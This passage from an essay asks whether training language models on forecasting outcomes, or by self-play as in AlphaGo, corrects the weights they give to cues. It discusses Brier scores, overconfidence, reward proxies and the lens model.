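The first two scores are calculated from the differences the study reports. Training on outcomes closed about a quarter of the gap between the starting model and the market. A group of seven models trained on 100,000 questions was significantly more accurate than o1, which was probably 10 to 100 times larger, but still less accurate than the market. These models are from 2025, and stronger ones may do better. Even so, comparing the same model before and after training shows that training on outcomes improved a judgement the model already had.

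The improvement in Brier score from 0.215 to 0.199 doesn't show that the training corrected any weights. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which analyses 3,000 Polymarket questions, warns that a low Brier score may be weak evidence of how well a model understands individual questions. If 10 per cent of events happen, always answering 10 per cent scores 0.09, which looks much better than the market's 0.151 on a different set of questions. A model can also lower its score by becoming less confident. A forecaster would get the same improvement of 0.016 by removing a consistent exaggeration of about 13 percentage points, without learning anything about which events are more likely. In the lens model's terms, this changes the scale of the predictions but barely affects their validity.

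To separate the two effects, researchers could write questions that vary a few known cues, use regression to estimate how much weight the model gives each cue before and after training, and compare those weights with the ones that best predict the outcomes. They would also need to test an equal-weighted sum of the cues, since that might match the trained model's accuracy without any training.

How the training uses each outcome also matters. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on 9,800 questions and tested them on 2,300 later ones. The models produced several forecasts for each question, and the training favoured those that came closer to what happened. If such a method uses only which of two forecasts was closer, it can reward overconfidence. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, a forecast of 90 per cent is closer than one of 70 per cent whenever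 the event happens, so it is favoured in 70 per cent of comparisons. But its average Brier score is worse, at 0.25 against 0.21.

Training can also teach a model to weight a cue badly. A post on the forum LessWrong, *scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for ai forecasting*, describes a question about whether a forecasting community would raise its estimate of the chance that certain American tax credits would start requiring domestic materials to above 5.7 per cent. The fine-tuned model found nine law and accounting firms that agreed on what the law said, and put the chance of such a rise at 74 per cent. The comparison model cited the lack of public pressure for new rules and gave 15 per cent. The answer was no. The firms were reliable about the law, but the law was only loosely connected to what the forecasters would do in the next few weeks. This is one case, chosen to illustrate a failure,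 but it resembles that of the bank loan officers who asked for good cues and then relied on them in the wrong way.

### Games, where outcomes are free

The best-known example of training on outcomes after imitation is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Its developers first trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players. The network then played against earlier versions of itself and was rewarded only for winning. The version trained this way won more than 80 per cent of its games against the version that had only imitated people, without any search through future moves.

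Go suits this kind of training unusually well because a computer can play millions of games, each with a definite result, and can try moves that no person would risk. The comparison doesn't show whether self-play corrected the weights of patterns learned from people, taught the network new patterns, or both. A year later AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo without training on any human games, so good features copied from people were useful in Go but not necessary.

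Self-play also had a drawback like the one that Yue and colleagues found in language models. Although the self-play network was stronger without search, the imitation network worked better in the complete program, which searched ahead, probably because human players consider a wider variety of promising moves.

Language models have since surpassed human experts in some fields, and have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Mathematics resembles Go in that a proof either works or doesn't, and a computer can often check it. These results show that training can take a model past the people whose writing it learned from. They are weak evidence about copied weights, because the developers also used larger models, better data, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and any of these could account for the progress.

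### What outcomes cannot correct

Chance limits how much a model can learn from each outcome, as it does with people. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, forecasting 70 per cent earns an average reward only 0.01 higher than forecasting 60 per cent. It would take about 340 such questions for the better forecast to lead by two standard errors. A model can get through them faster than a parole board because it can work on thousands of questions at once and pool what it learns, but it still has to wait for the outcomes. Questions that resolve within 90 days are convenient for training, but a model trained only on them may learn weights that suit short-term events.

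When outcomes are slow to arrive, developers are likely to reward something that arrives sooner, such as a reviewer's score. Training then moves the model's weights towards the reviewer's. In the example with two features, a model that starts with equal weights has a correlation of 0.98 with the best prediction. If reviewers with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 supplied the rewards, successful training would lower this to 0.74. The reviewers' scores would rise throughout, so the developer would see only improvement.

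Some features are also much easier for a model to detect than others. For example, checking whether a budget adds up is easier than telling whether an aim is worthwhile. Suppose the model reads the budget perfectly, but its reading of the aim correlates only 0.55 with the aim's real quality. Training on outcomes will then give the budget more weight than the aim, although the aim matters more. This weighting is right given such poor information, but the best achievable validity falls from 0.50 to 0.36, slightly below that of the badly weighted copy when it could read both features. Reweighting cannot make up for poor coding of the features, and the argument from human judges assumes that the coding is good. Zhao and colleagues found a possible instance of this preference for easily detected features. Their smallest models settled on simple, code-like solutions, while models with 1 billion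 parameters, trained on the same text, moved towards prose.

Some judgements, such as Dawes's "professional self-actualization" or the insight of an essay, have no outcome to measure them against. Developers can reward the model according to experts' ratings, but this again trains it to weight features as the experts do. Dawes's solution, an equal-weighted sum of the features, needs no reward, and a model could score each feature for the sum.
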